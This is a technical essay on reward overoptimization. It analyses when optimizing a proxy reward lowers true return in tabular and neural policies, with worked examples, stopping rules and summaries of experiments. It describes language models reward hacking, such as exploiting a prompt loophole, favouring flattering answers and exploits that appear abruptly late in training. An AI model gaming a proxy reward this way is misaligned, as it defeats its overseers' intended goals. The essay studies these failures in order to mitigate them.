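Averaged over all the runs, the rule lost about 26% of the true reward to prevent a fall that would have happened in about a fifth of cases, and many of those falls were small. In every family, at least one run lost nearly all of its true reward.

Stopping early usually led to a lower true return than continuing, even in runs where the true return would have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, which suggests that stopping helps on average only if the drop would exceed about 0.21 of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose (R² = 0.23), so some runs with smaller drops gained from stopping and some with larger drops lost.

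The rule would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest, because the threshold for each run appears to come from the actual angle between the two rewards, which a designer wouldn't know. A cautious designer would choose a larger bound, which would make the rule stop at the same point or earlier. The losses were smaller when the angle was small, so a more accurate proxy makes falls less likely and also reduces the reward lost by guarding against them.

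In the comments on the post by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader predicted that the rule would stop too early to be useful. The reader's example was the video game Mario, with a proxy that rewards moving right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule might have to stop before Mario learns to jump, in case falling into pits is the true goal. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle can rule out such perverse goals. The results in the table partly support both commenters. The rule lost almost no reward in half of the random problems, but in the cliff worlds a typical run lost over two-fifths of the reward.

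Karwowski and colleagues accept that the rule can lose a lot of reward and recommend it for situations where avoiding a fall matters much more than performance. They did not run a similar test of the worst-case alternative in Proposition 4. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* develops a related approach that repeatedly finds the worst reward still consistent with the proxy and trains the policy on it. On the tabular problems, this training might recover some of the reward that early stopping loses, since it can reach policies outside the optimizer's original path.

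## What changes when the policy is a neural network

Some of the tabular results depend only on how a policy's return follows from its occupancy measure, so they hold for any policy. Others assume the optimizer can move freely through the whole polytope, which it generally can't do when the policy is a neural network.

### Linear returns and the language-model simplex

The formula J(π) = η · R holds for a neural policy exactly as it does for a tabular one. It holds even though the reward model is itself a large nonlinear network, because the return only has to be linear in how often each response occurs, not in the words of the response. The reward model gives each response one score, and the expected score is the sum of these scores weighted by the responses' probabilities.

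The sets of states and actions don't have to be finite either. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the occupancy measures of a continuous problem are exactly the solutions of a linear balance condition, with an integral in place of the sum of the finite case. These measures still form a convex set, though it may have infinitely many corners.

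Linearity fails when the objective depends on more than the expected reward over states and actions. For example, a KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, so no fixed reward function can reproduce it. Risk aversion, the subject of *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), is another example. A model that always scores 5 has the same expected reward as one that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability, but a risk-averse designer would prefer the first.

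Milosevic and Scherf add exploration, diversity and imitation to the list. They point out that any smooth objective is approximately linear near the current policy, with its partial derivatives as the reward entries. These entries change as the policy changes. If the designer's real objective is of this kind, for instance because they want varied stories, it can peak inside the polytope, in which case the later fall is unrelated to any face.

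For a language model answering one prompt, the polytope is a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. It has one corner for each possible response, representing the policy that always gives that response. With 100-token responses, there are about 10^470 corners.

Even an optimizer with a full table would behave differently in this simplex than in the small examples. Nearly all the corners are gibberish strings, and a trained reference policy gives most of them far less probability than a uniform distribution would. Steepest ascent would therefore hit a face almost immediately, when the probability of some low-scoring gibberish string reached zero. The initial rise in true return is guaranteed only up to that face, so the guarantee covers very little movement here. The projected angle is also hard to interpret because it mostly reflects how the two rewards score gibberish.

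The angle even depends on what counts as an action. Suppose that a reply consists of two tokens, each A or B. The proxy gives AA a score of 1 and BB a score of −1, the true reward gives AB a score of 1 and BA a score of −1, and all other scores are zero. If the whole reply is one action, the projected angle is 90 degrees. If each token is an action and there is no discounting, it is 120 degrees. A is the better first token under both rewards, but the better second token is A under the proxy and B under the true reward. When each token is an action, changing the first token covers more distance, so the agreement on that token counts for less. A bound on the angle therefore means little unless the designer also says what counts as an action.

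### The part of the polytope a network can reach

With many prompts, the polytope combines one simplex per prompt, but a network can't move through each simplex independently, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. It also has too few parameters to move in every direction within even one simplex. A model with a trillion parameters can move in at most 10^12 independent directions, while the simplex for a single prompt has about 10^470.

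The reachable part is usually curved as well. Suppose a very simple model chooses the second token without looking at the first. Its probabilities then always satisfy

P(AA) × P(BB) = P(AB) × P(BA)

which describes a saddle-shaped surface inside the tetrahedron of all possible policies. The surface includes all four corners, so the model can learn to give any single reply every time. But it can't give AA half the time and BB half the time, although that policy lies on the straight line between two corners it can reach. The reachable set is therefore not convex.

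*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* derives equations of the same form for a "blind" controller, which can't observe the state and so has to use the same action probabilities in every state. A blind thermostat can only choose how often to run the heater. Its occupancy measures form a curve through the 51-dimensional polytope, from "always off" to "always on". The return is still linear in occupancy, but it can rise and fall repeatedly along the curve. The paper gives examples of blind controllers where both ends of the curve are strict local maxima, so an optimizer can get stuck at the worse end, which can't happen in the full polytope.

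The same paper shows that blending the action probabilities of two tabular policies moves the occupancy measure along a straight line if the policies differ in only one state, but can move it along a curve if they differ in several. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in value functions, which list the expected return from each state. Blends of two policies that differ in several states can trace curves along which a state's value rises and then falls. Training can avoid such curves in a tabular policy by changing the action probabilities in one state at a time, but changing a parameter of a network changes them in many states at once.

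It is less clear how restrictive this is for real networks. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) describes the sets of policies that deep networks can represent as often highly non-convex, but only in a general discussion, without measuring them. For simulated robots, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) prove in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* that training a very wide two-layer network by policy gradients leads only to states on a low-dimensional surface. The surface's dimension grows at most in proportion to the number of action variables, however many variables describe the state. Their estimates in four standard simulated environments agree with this bound. However, the proof treats the network as linear in its parameters and the environment as deterministic, and it is about the states the robot reaches rather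 than occupancy measures.

### Which guarantees need the full table

According to Proposition 3, proxy gains only slow down along the path of steepest ascent. The proof relies on being able to move in a straight line between points on the path. When the reachable set is curved, that line may leave the set, and the proposition can fail.

It does fail for the two-token model. Let the proxy reward be 1 for BB and 0 for every other reply, and let the model start with a 10% chance of B at each position. At first, steepest ascent along the surface gains only 0.09 in proxy return per unit of distance, because raising the chance of B mostly produces more AB and BA replies. The rate rises to 0.71 when B has a 50% chance at each position, and it approaches 0.82 as that chance approaches 100%.

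This is a problem for the stopping rule. With a bound of 30 degrees on the angle, the threshold is 0.43, so the rule stops training before the model has learned anything and loses 99% of the available proxy return. This is an extreme case of the needlessly early stopping that Karwowski and colleagues allowed for on irregular paths.

Theorem 1 still holds because it doesn't depend on what lies between the two policies it compares. In the two-token model, a designer can apply it directly to the policies at the start and end of training. Proxy return rises by 0.99 over the distance of 1.29 between them, or 0.77 per unit, which guarantees that the final policy is better than the starting policy under every true reward within 62 degrees of the proxy. For networks, checking each new policy against the starting policy may therefore be more useful than checking each step. However, the true return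 may still dip along the way or peak before the end.

| Result | What it relies on | With a neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return equals occupancy times reward | Nothing about the type of policy | Holds |
| The angle is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike (Proposition 2) | The full set of policies | Zero still guarantees the same ranking, but rewards at other angles may also rank every reachable policy alike |
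| True return rises at first if the angle is below 90 degrees | A start in the interior and free movement in every direction | Can fail at the first step |
| Proxy gains only slow down (Proposition 3) | A convex set | Can fail |
| Test for whether a move is safe (Theorem 1) | The two occupancy measures | Holds |
| Stopping rule (Corollary 1) | Theorem 1 for safety, Proposition 3 to avoid stopping needlessly early | Safe with correct inputs, but may stop far too early |
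| Worst-case return (Proposition 4) | Convexity, but only for the claim that every local maximum is global | The formula holds, but training may get stuck at a local maximum |

### How the first step can lower true return

The failure of the initial rise matters most for the mechanism claim, because the true reward can then fall for a reason that doesn't involve a face. To see how, let φ be the network's parameters and let D be the Jacobian of the occupancy measure with respect to φ. D has one row for each occupancy entry and one column for each parameter, and each of its elements is the rate at which that occupancy entry changes with that parameter.

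By the chain rule, the gradient of the proxy return with respect to the parameters is DᵀR1. A small training step of size ε adds εDᵀR1 to φ. The occupancy measure then changes by D times that amount:

change in η ≈ ε D Dᵀ R1 = ε K R1, where K = D Dᵀ

The true return therefore changes by about ε R0ᵀK R1. The proxy return changes by ε R1ᵀK R1, which can't be negative because it equals ε times the squared length of the gradient.

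If the network could move equally easily in every direction within the polytope, K would only rescale the projected proxy, and the true return would rise whenever the angle was below 90 degrees. In a real network, K also describes side effects, with each off-diagonal entry measuring how much a push towards one behaviour changes the frequency of another.

For example, suppose that an assistant's policy can move in two directions, towards politeness and towards accuracy. The proxy rewards only politeness, so R1 = (1, 0). The true reward is at 60 degrees to it, R0 = (0.5, 0.87), and values accuracy more. Because of shared parameters, each unit of politeness gained costs 0.8 units of accuracy:

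K = [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

The first step moves the policy in the direction KR1 = (1, −0.8). The proxy return rises at a rate of 1, while the true return changes at a rate of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If the two behaviours had separate parameters, the true return would have risen at a rate of 0.5. The policy stays in the interior of the polytope throughout, so the true return falls without the policy reaching a face.

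How small the angle has to be to rule this out depends on the condition number κ of K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. It measures how much more readily the network moves in its easiest direction than in its hardest. The angle between R1 and KR1 has a cosine of at least 2√κ/(κ + 1). In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from KR1 and the two angles add up. The initial rise is therefore guaranteed only if

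sin θ < 2√κ/(κ + 1)

In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ is 9 and the limit is 37 degrees. The limit falls to 11 degrees when κ is 100 and to about 1 degree when κ is 10,000. For a language model the limit is zero, since there are many directions in which the model can't move at all.

This limit is for the worst case, and the typical case may be much better. If the true reward is equally likely to lie on any side of the proxy, its expected initial change is positive whenever the proxy is rising and the angle between them is below 90 degrees. In high dimensions, the actual change will usually be close to that average. With 1,000 dimensions, a 60-degree angle and κ = 9, the true reward would initially fall only if its change were more than 13 standard deviations below average, even for the least favourable K.

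There is some reason to think the proxy's errors are related to the network's side effects. Reward models and policies are often built from similar pretrained networks, and a feature that the reward model scores too highly, such as a confident tone, may also be easy for the policy to amplify across all its answers.

An experimenter can test this without computing K. R0ᵀK R1 is the dot product of DᵀR0 and DᵀR1, which are the gradients of the true and proxy returns with respect to the network's parameters, so the experimenter can estimate these gradients and measure the angle between them. In the politeness example, this angle is 110 degrees, while the projected angle is 60 degrees. For the quantity claim, the gradient angle is probably the better predictor, at least for the next few steps.

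### Side effects in real language models

Researchers study a close relative of K called the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input changes a network's raw outputs on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a decomposition by Ren and Sutherland (2024) to describe how a training step on one prompt changes a model's log-probabilities on another. The change is the product of the step size and three matrices. The first matrix, which is applied last, converts changes in raw outputs into changes in log-probabilities. The second is the kernel, and the third is the direction in which the training example pushes the outputs on its own prompt. The paper follows only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to preference training and to GRPO, a policy-gradient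 method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

If the kernel stayed fixed during training, a designer could measure it once at the start. The evidence that it stays fixed is encouraging but incomplete. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves as a fixed kernel predicts if the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier work assumed fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation that a fixed kernel implies, but did not measure how close. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed the weaker property that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable.

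*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives the most specific figure. The kernel's size changed during fine-tuning, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed high, for example above 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 still allows a difference of 14% of the kernel's size, which could completely change the directions in which the network moves least. These directions help determine κ. Even if the kernel were fixed, K wouldn't be constant, because it also depends on the current probabilities of the responses.

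Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, because they changed how training updates the network while keeping the rewards the same. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it collect the proxy reward without solving the problem. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

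With ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. In the other runs, Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean data and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. They then projected every reinforcement-learning gradient onto the top one, five or ten of these directions. After two passes, the true reward in these runs was still between 0.51 and 0.53.

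All these runs used the same model, polytope and pair of rewards, so the rewards alone can't determine when the true reward falls. The projection changes K in the formula by removing most of the directions in which the network could learn to use the loophole.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right directions. The projection also discards much of each gradient, and the proxy reward rose more slowly in the projected runs, so these models may have been at an earlier stage of the same curve. Two passes take roughly 190 steps at the reported batch sizes. Deng and colleagues report that the runs with five and ten directions avoided the loophole until step 200, so the method may only delay the fall in true reward. The run with one direction avoided the loophole for all 400 steps. Comparing true reward at equal levels of proxy reward would help separate the two explanations,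 as would projecting onto the same number of random directions.

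## The paths that real optimizers take

The commenter who objected to random rewards on the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues also doubted that the path through the polytope resembles real training. The commenter wrote that reinforcement learning on language models is "probably extremely dissimilar" from gradient ascent over occupancy measures or from value iteration, so the results don't directly carry over. The commenter was probably Alexander Turner, since the comment mentions proving "the power-seeking theorems" during a PhD and Turner worked on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Another reader in the thread distinguished gradients over policies, which practitioners use, from gradients over occupancy measures, which the theory uses.

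The objection is easiest to test on a single prompt, where the occupancy of each response is its probability. In this case, two common idealizations of language-model training lead to a policy called the exponential tilt. Its path differs from steepest ascent, as the commenter suspected, but the true return can still rise and then fall along it.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

Suppose training maximizes the proxy return minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the solution. Each response y keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward:

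π_β(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(β R1(y)) / Z(β), with β = 1/λ

Z(β) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0 the tilt is the reference policy, and as β grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring response.

The proof takes one line. Writing out KL(π ‖ π_β) and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

J1(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/β = (log Z(β) − KL(π ‖ π_β))/β

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last KL divergence depends on π. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so the tilt is the unique best policy. If a network can't represent the tilt exactly, its best policy is the one it can represent with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β), though training may get stuck before finding it.

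The tilt is closer to the tabular experiments than the objection implies. With a single state, both optimizers that Karwowski and colleagues used produce tilts of the uniform policy, with β = 1/α. For maximal causal entropy, this holds because a policy's entropy equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. The optimization pressures they used correspond to β from about 0.2 to about 100.

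The tilt also avoids a problem with the projected angle, which depended on whether an action was a whole reply or a single token. The KL divergence between two policies over replies equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the penalized objective and its solution are the same either way. This equivalence can fail when an agent acts in a random environment. The agent can change the probabilities of its actions but not how the environment responds to them, so it may be unable to tilt the probabilities of whole episodes.

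### Natural policy gradient follows the same path

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, but the tilt can still describe the path an optimizer takes toward that policy.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The gradient of the proxy return J1 with respect to the logit of y is π(y)(R1(y) − J1). The full gradient vector is F R1, where F is the matrix with diagonal entries π(y)(1 − π(y)) and off-diagonal entries −π(y)π(y′).

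An ordinary gradient step adds this vector to the logits. Natural policy gradient instead takes the step that raises the return fastest per unit of change in the policy, measured by KL divergence. For small changes, F determines how much KL divergence a change in logits produces, so the method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F. (F has no inverse in the direction that shifts all logits equally, but such a shift doesn't change the policy.) The result is R1, so each logit rises at a constant rate equal to its response's proxy reward, and after time t the policy is the tilt with β = t.

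The matrix K turns a proxy reward into a change in occupancy. Natural policy gradient has K = F, ordinary policy gradient has K = F², and steepest ascent inside the polytope has K = M, the projection that defines the projected angle. F and F² both multiply the change in a rare response by its small probability, but M does not. None of these matrices accounts for the side effects of shared parameters, so the tilt is still an idealization of a neural policy.

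### Where the true return peaks

Differentiating the tilt with respect to β gives two simple formulas:

rate of change of true return = Cov(R0, R1)

rate of change of KL divergence = β × Var(R1)

Both the covariance and the variance are taken over responses from the current policy π_β. The true return rises as long as the two rewards are positively correlated over these responses, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. At every finite β, every response that had nonzero probability at the start still has nonzero probability, so the peak comes before the policy reaches any new face of the polytope.

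The three-reply example with a uniform reference policy shows how this differs from steepest ascent. The flattering reply has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.2, the honest reply has a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 1, and the blank reply has 0 for both.

| β | Flattering | Honest | Blank | Proxy return | True return | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
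| 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.004% | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

Under the tilt, the true return peaks at 0.48 when β is about 1.92, with 8% of replies still blank. Steepest ascent reaches 0.56 because it removes every blank reply before it starts replacing honest replies with flattering ones, while the tilt does both at once. Ordinary policy gradient on the same logits peaks at only about 0.45, with 17% of replies blank. All three paths end at 0.20, but the height of the peak depends on the path as well as on the two rewards and the polytope.

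The covariance can be split into pairs of replies. Each pair contributes the product of the two probabilities, the difference in true reward and the difference in proxy reward. In the example this gives

Cov(R0, R1) = 0.8 × P(honest) × P(blank) + 0.2 × P(flattering) × P(blank) − 0.16 × P(flattering) × P(honest)

The two rewards agree about both pairs that include the blank reply and disagree about the third. As the probability of the blank reply approaches zero, the positive terms from the first two pairs vanish. This is a smooth version of the polytope mechanism, in which the true return falls because the optimizer has used up the improvements that both rewards favour.

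The same calculation could help distinguish this mechanism from the one Gao and colleagues favour, in which the proxy is wrong mainly on unusual responses. If the polytope account is right, the covariance turns negative mainly because agreeing pairs lose weight, whereas under the other account it turns negative because new disagreeing pairs gain weight. An experimenter could sample responses at several points in training, score them with both rewards and see which change came first. The test requires a trustworthy true reward but no occupancy measures. For a network, the covariance is only a guide, since side effects can change the true return in ways the formula omits.

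### A square-root law for the early gain

While β is small, the covariance and variance stay close to their values under the reference policy. The true return then grows by about β × Cov(R0, R1), and the KL divergence by about β² × Var(R1)/2. Eliminating β gives

early gain in true return ≈ ρσ√(2 × KL)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the same policy. With ρ = 0.6 and σ = 1, moving 0.02 nats from the reference gains about 0.12, and it takes four times that distance to double the gain.

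The correlation ρ replaces the projected angle. When the reference policy is uniform, ρ equals the cosine of that angle (0.5 in the three-reply example). Otherwise, ρ weights each response by how often the reference policy gives it. For a language model, the gibberish strings that dominate the angle therefore barely affect ρ, and a designer can estimate ρ from ordinary samples.

With many prompts, the designer should compute the covariance and variance within each prompt and then average them across prompts. Pooling the responses first can overstate ρ, because both rewards may be higher on easy prompts even if they are uncorrelated within each prompt.

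The formula soon overestimates the gain in the three-reply example. At 0.02 nats it predicts a gain of 0.043, but the actual gain is 0.039. At the peak it predicts 0.14, but the actual gain is 0.08.

The formula also can't predict a fall in true return, because a square root never decreases. If the two rewards were jointly normal under the reference policy, tilting would shift their means but leave their covariance unchanged. The formula would then be exact at any distance, and with a positive correlation the true return would keep rising. A fall therefore depends on how the rewards depart from joint normality, especially among the highest-scoring responses, and ρ doesn't measure that departure.

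The first sign of trouble is the curvature of the true return, which is the rate at which the covariance changes. At the start of the path, this rate equals the average of (R0 − J0)(R1 − J1)², which is negative when responses with unusually high or low proxy scores tend to be worse than average. It is about −0.05 in the three-reply example and slightly positive for the mirror-image true reward, which gives 1 for flattery, 0 for honesty and 0.2 for a blank reply. Under steepest ascent, the true return was identical for these two rewards until the path reached the edge. Under the tilt, the returns separate early. The original reward gives 0.47 at β = 1 and 0.48 at β = 2, while the mirror image gives 0.49 and 0.57. A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward therefore gets some warning.

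The warning may be too faint to notice if the proxy's only error is on a rare reply. In the problem with 1,001 replies, where the proxy overrates a single exploit, the correlation under the uniform policy is 0.998. Along the tilt, the true return peaks at 0.995 when β is about 7.7. It is still 0.90 at β = 40, then drops to about 0.50 at β = 62 and 0.14 at β = 80. An experimenter who stopped at β = 30 would probably conclude that the proxy was safe.

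### Which errors can cause a fall

Gans models an imperfect proxy as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. He shows that optimization then multiplies the probability of each quality level by an extra factor, which depends on how common the spurious feature is at that level.

The covariance formula makes the condition for a fall explicit. If the proxy gives weight w to quality q and 1 − w to the spurious feature s, the true return changes at the rate

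w × Var(q) + (1 − w) × Cov(q, s)

The first term is never negative, so the true return can fall only if quality and the spurious feature are negatively correlated under the current policy, and strongly enough to outweigh that term.

A feature that is independent of quality under the reference policy can't cause a fall. The tilt multiplies each probability by one factor for quality and another for the feature, so the two stay independent at every β. The proxy wastes some of its KL divergence on the feature, which makes the improvement less efficient but doesn't reverse it. (Hard selection can behave differently. If a system keeps only responses above a high cut-off, a few extreme errors can fill the selected set with mediocre responses.)

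Independence is a strong assumption for a language model because many features of an answer share the same limited space. A fixed-length answer with more reassurance has less room for explanation. The two features might be uncorrelated in ordinary answers but trade off among the highest-scoring ones, in which case the negative correlation would appear only after some optimization.

### The stopping rule on a curved path

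With the correct bound of 60 degrees, the stopping rule halts the tilt in the three-reply example at β = 1.92, exactly where the true return peaks. The proxy return gained per unit of distance starts at 0.75 and falls to the threshold of 0.65 at that point. The match is guaranteed here because the polytope has only two dimensions and the true reward is as far from the proxy as the bound allows.

One reader of the forum post worried that policies stopped before the boundary would be quite random, and so unpredictable. The tilt makes this problem worse. When the rule stops the tilt, 8% of the policy's replies are blank, compared with none when it stops steepest ascent.

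A bigger problem is that the tilt doesn't always take the steepest direction, so its proxy gain per unit of distance can rise during training. Suppose three replies have proxy rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and the reference policy gives the best one a millionth of the time and the other two equally often. At first the tilt mostly moves probability from the worst reply to the middle one, which gains 0.14 in proxy return per unit of distance. Later it moves probability from the middle reply to the best one, which gains 0.57 per unit. With a bound of 30 degrees the threshold is 0.37. The initial gain is below that, so the rule stops training at the start and loses nearly all of the available improvement.

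Someone on the forum, probably the person who raised the original objection, had asked whether a path might first follow the boundary and then head towards the proxy. Proposition 3 rules this out for steepest ascent, but a tilt from a lopsided reference policy takes almost exactly this path, because it starts very close to an edge. Karwowski and colleagues expected gains to slow for most optimizers, as they do for steepest ascent, but many language-model reference policies are at least as lopsided as this one.

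The gains slow again when distance is measured by KL divergence. The proxy return then grows by exactly 1/β per nat, which falls as β rises. This is the rate at which the proxy return grows, Var(R1), divided by the rate at which KL grows. But at a given β, the gain per nat is the same for every proxy, good or bad, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

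Even where the tilt gives the right path, it says little about how quickly ordinary training moves along it. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show that the speed depends on how much the reward varies among the model's own responses. For a single prompt, they prove that the length of the gradient is at most

6 × L × G × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

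where L is the maximum response length and G measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its parameters. If nearly all the likely responses get the same score, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even if a much better response exists. The bound extends to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can gain by changing the policy. Optimizers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch don't solve the problem either, because the prompts with more variation still dominate the batch.

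Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two older language models, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward and plenty of room for improvement, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. A short phase of supervised training on good answers beforehand helped. For some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

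Natural policy gradient applies the same β to every prompt, while ordinary training moves quickly on some prompts and slowly on others. Under ordinary training, a model may be well past its peak true return on the fast prompts before it has improved on the slow ones. The average true return could still be rising at that point, or look flat. Experimenters should therefore examine the curve for each group of prompts before concluding that a neural policy has a single peak.

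Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from the gradient to training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that the time needed to raise any reward, proxy or true, by a given amount is at least proportional to the −1/3 power of the proxy's average variance under the initial policy. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this lower bound ten times larger. The proof assumes exact gradients, but their experiments with sampled gradients and models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. In some experiments, training on a proxy with higher variance raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

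That last result is hard to reconcile with the quantity claim. The true reward is at an angle of zero to itself, so ranking proxies by angle would always put it first. But a small angle can't guarantee the best result after a fixed number of training steps, because a less accurate proxy may move the policy further. Comparing proxies at equal KL divergence removes part of this problem. For example, doubling every proxy score doubles the speed along the tilt but doesn't change the true return at each KL divergence.

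### Exploits that the sampler has not found

Training with sampled responses can reward an exploit only after the model has produced it. If each response is an exploit with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p stays at one in a million throughout training and the model generates 512 responses per step. The chance that the exploit has appeared at least once is about 23% after 500 steps and 40% after 1,000. The exploit would appear within about 200 steps in one run in ten, and in another one in ten it would still not have appeared after 4,500.

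The tilt has no such delay. It raises the exploit's probability from the start, by a factor of exp(β × Δ) relative to ordinary responses, where Δ is the exploit's advantage in proxy score. With Δ = 1, the exploit makes up about half of all responses at β = 14. Ordinary policy gradient is far slower, even without sampling error, because it changes a response's logit in proportion to the response's current probability. If all other responses score the same, it takes about a million units of training time to reach the point that natural policy gradient reaches in 14.

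A KL-penalized run may therefore look safe because it is still far from the optimum of its objective. With β = 14, half of the responses at that optimum would be exploits, although the model might train for thousands of steps without producing one. Further training could sharply lower the true return with no change in the rewards or the penalty.

Once the model produces the exploit, several features of common algorithms can make the fall abrupt. Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If seven of eight responses score the same and the eighth is an exploit that scores slightly higher, the exploit gets a weight of √7, or about 2.6, however small the difference in score.

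PPO's limit on each update may not prevent this. Razin, Zhou and colleagues analyse a version that treats the whole response as one action, where a common setting removes the incentive to raise a response's probability by more than 20% in one update. But many implementations apply the limit to each token separately. Raising the probability of every token in a 100-token response by 20% would multiply the response's probability by about 80 million, more than enough to make a one-in-a-million exploit common.

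Sampling should therefore delay a fall and make it steeper, at least for an all-or-nothing exploit. Averaging many runs would hide the steepness, since sudden drops at different times average out to a gradual decline. Because of the delay, a short run without a fall is weak evidence that the proxy has no exploit.

When an exploit comes in degrees, training can reach it gradually, without a lucky discovery. For example, a model will already give some slightly flattering answers, and if these score slightly higher, each update makes more flattering answers more likely. Shared parameters can also raise the probability of an exploit before the model first produces it, or lower it so far that the model never does. In that case, p under the reference policy is a poor predictor of when true reward will fall.

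## Experiments with neural policies in simulators and coding tasks

Several groups have trained neural policies on flawed proxies while measuring the true outcome separately. Their results are mainly evidence about the shape and mechanism claims. No published study seems to have measured the projected angle for a neural policy or tried the polytope stopping rule on one, so the evidence on the quantity and remedy claims is indirect.

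### Network size and training time in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed proxies for four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. They trained networks on the proxies, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and compared the true reward of the trained policies.

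| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger policies have lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, with an abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes, with an abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, with an abrupt drop |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | No |
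| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes, with an abrupt drop |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes, without an abrupt drop |

In one traffic task, the network controls some of the cars that join a highway from a ramp. Small networks merge their cars, which slows the other traffic slightly. Large networks stop their cars on the ramp, which raises the average speed on the highway but leaves the passengers on the ramp stuck. The small networks could probably represent this policy too, since stopping a car shouldn't require a large network, but they didn't learn it in training.

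The insulin task shows a milder conflict. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

The abrupt drops in true reward are between networks of different sizes, each trained in a separate run, so they don't show that true reward drops abruptly during training. Two runs that end at different corners of the polytope can differ greatly in true reward even if both got there gradually. The drops are compatible with the polytope model but don't specifically support it.

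Pan and colleagues' experiment with training time is the one relevant to the shape claim. They used the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. The same proxy caused no fall when they varied network size, so comparing finished policies can miss overoptimization that happens within a training run.

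### Whether larger policies follow the same path

Effects of network size are hard to explain with the polytope model, because it contains no policy parameters. One explanation consistent with the model is that a more capable policy could move further along the same path. The results for network size fit this explanation, because the larger policies usually had a higher proxy reward as well as a lower true reward.

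If the reply is right, two policies with the same proxy return should have the same true return, regardless of their capabilities. Two other experiments by Pan and colleagues cast some doubt on this. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the network's chosen accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. Making the step finer left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulator, they gave the network better information by testing more of the population. The proxy reward barely changed, while the true reward fell slightly.

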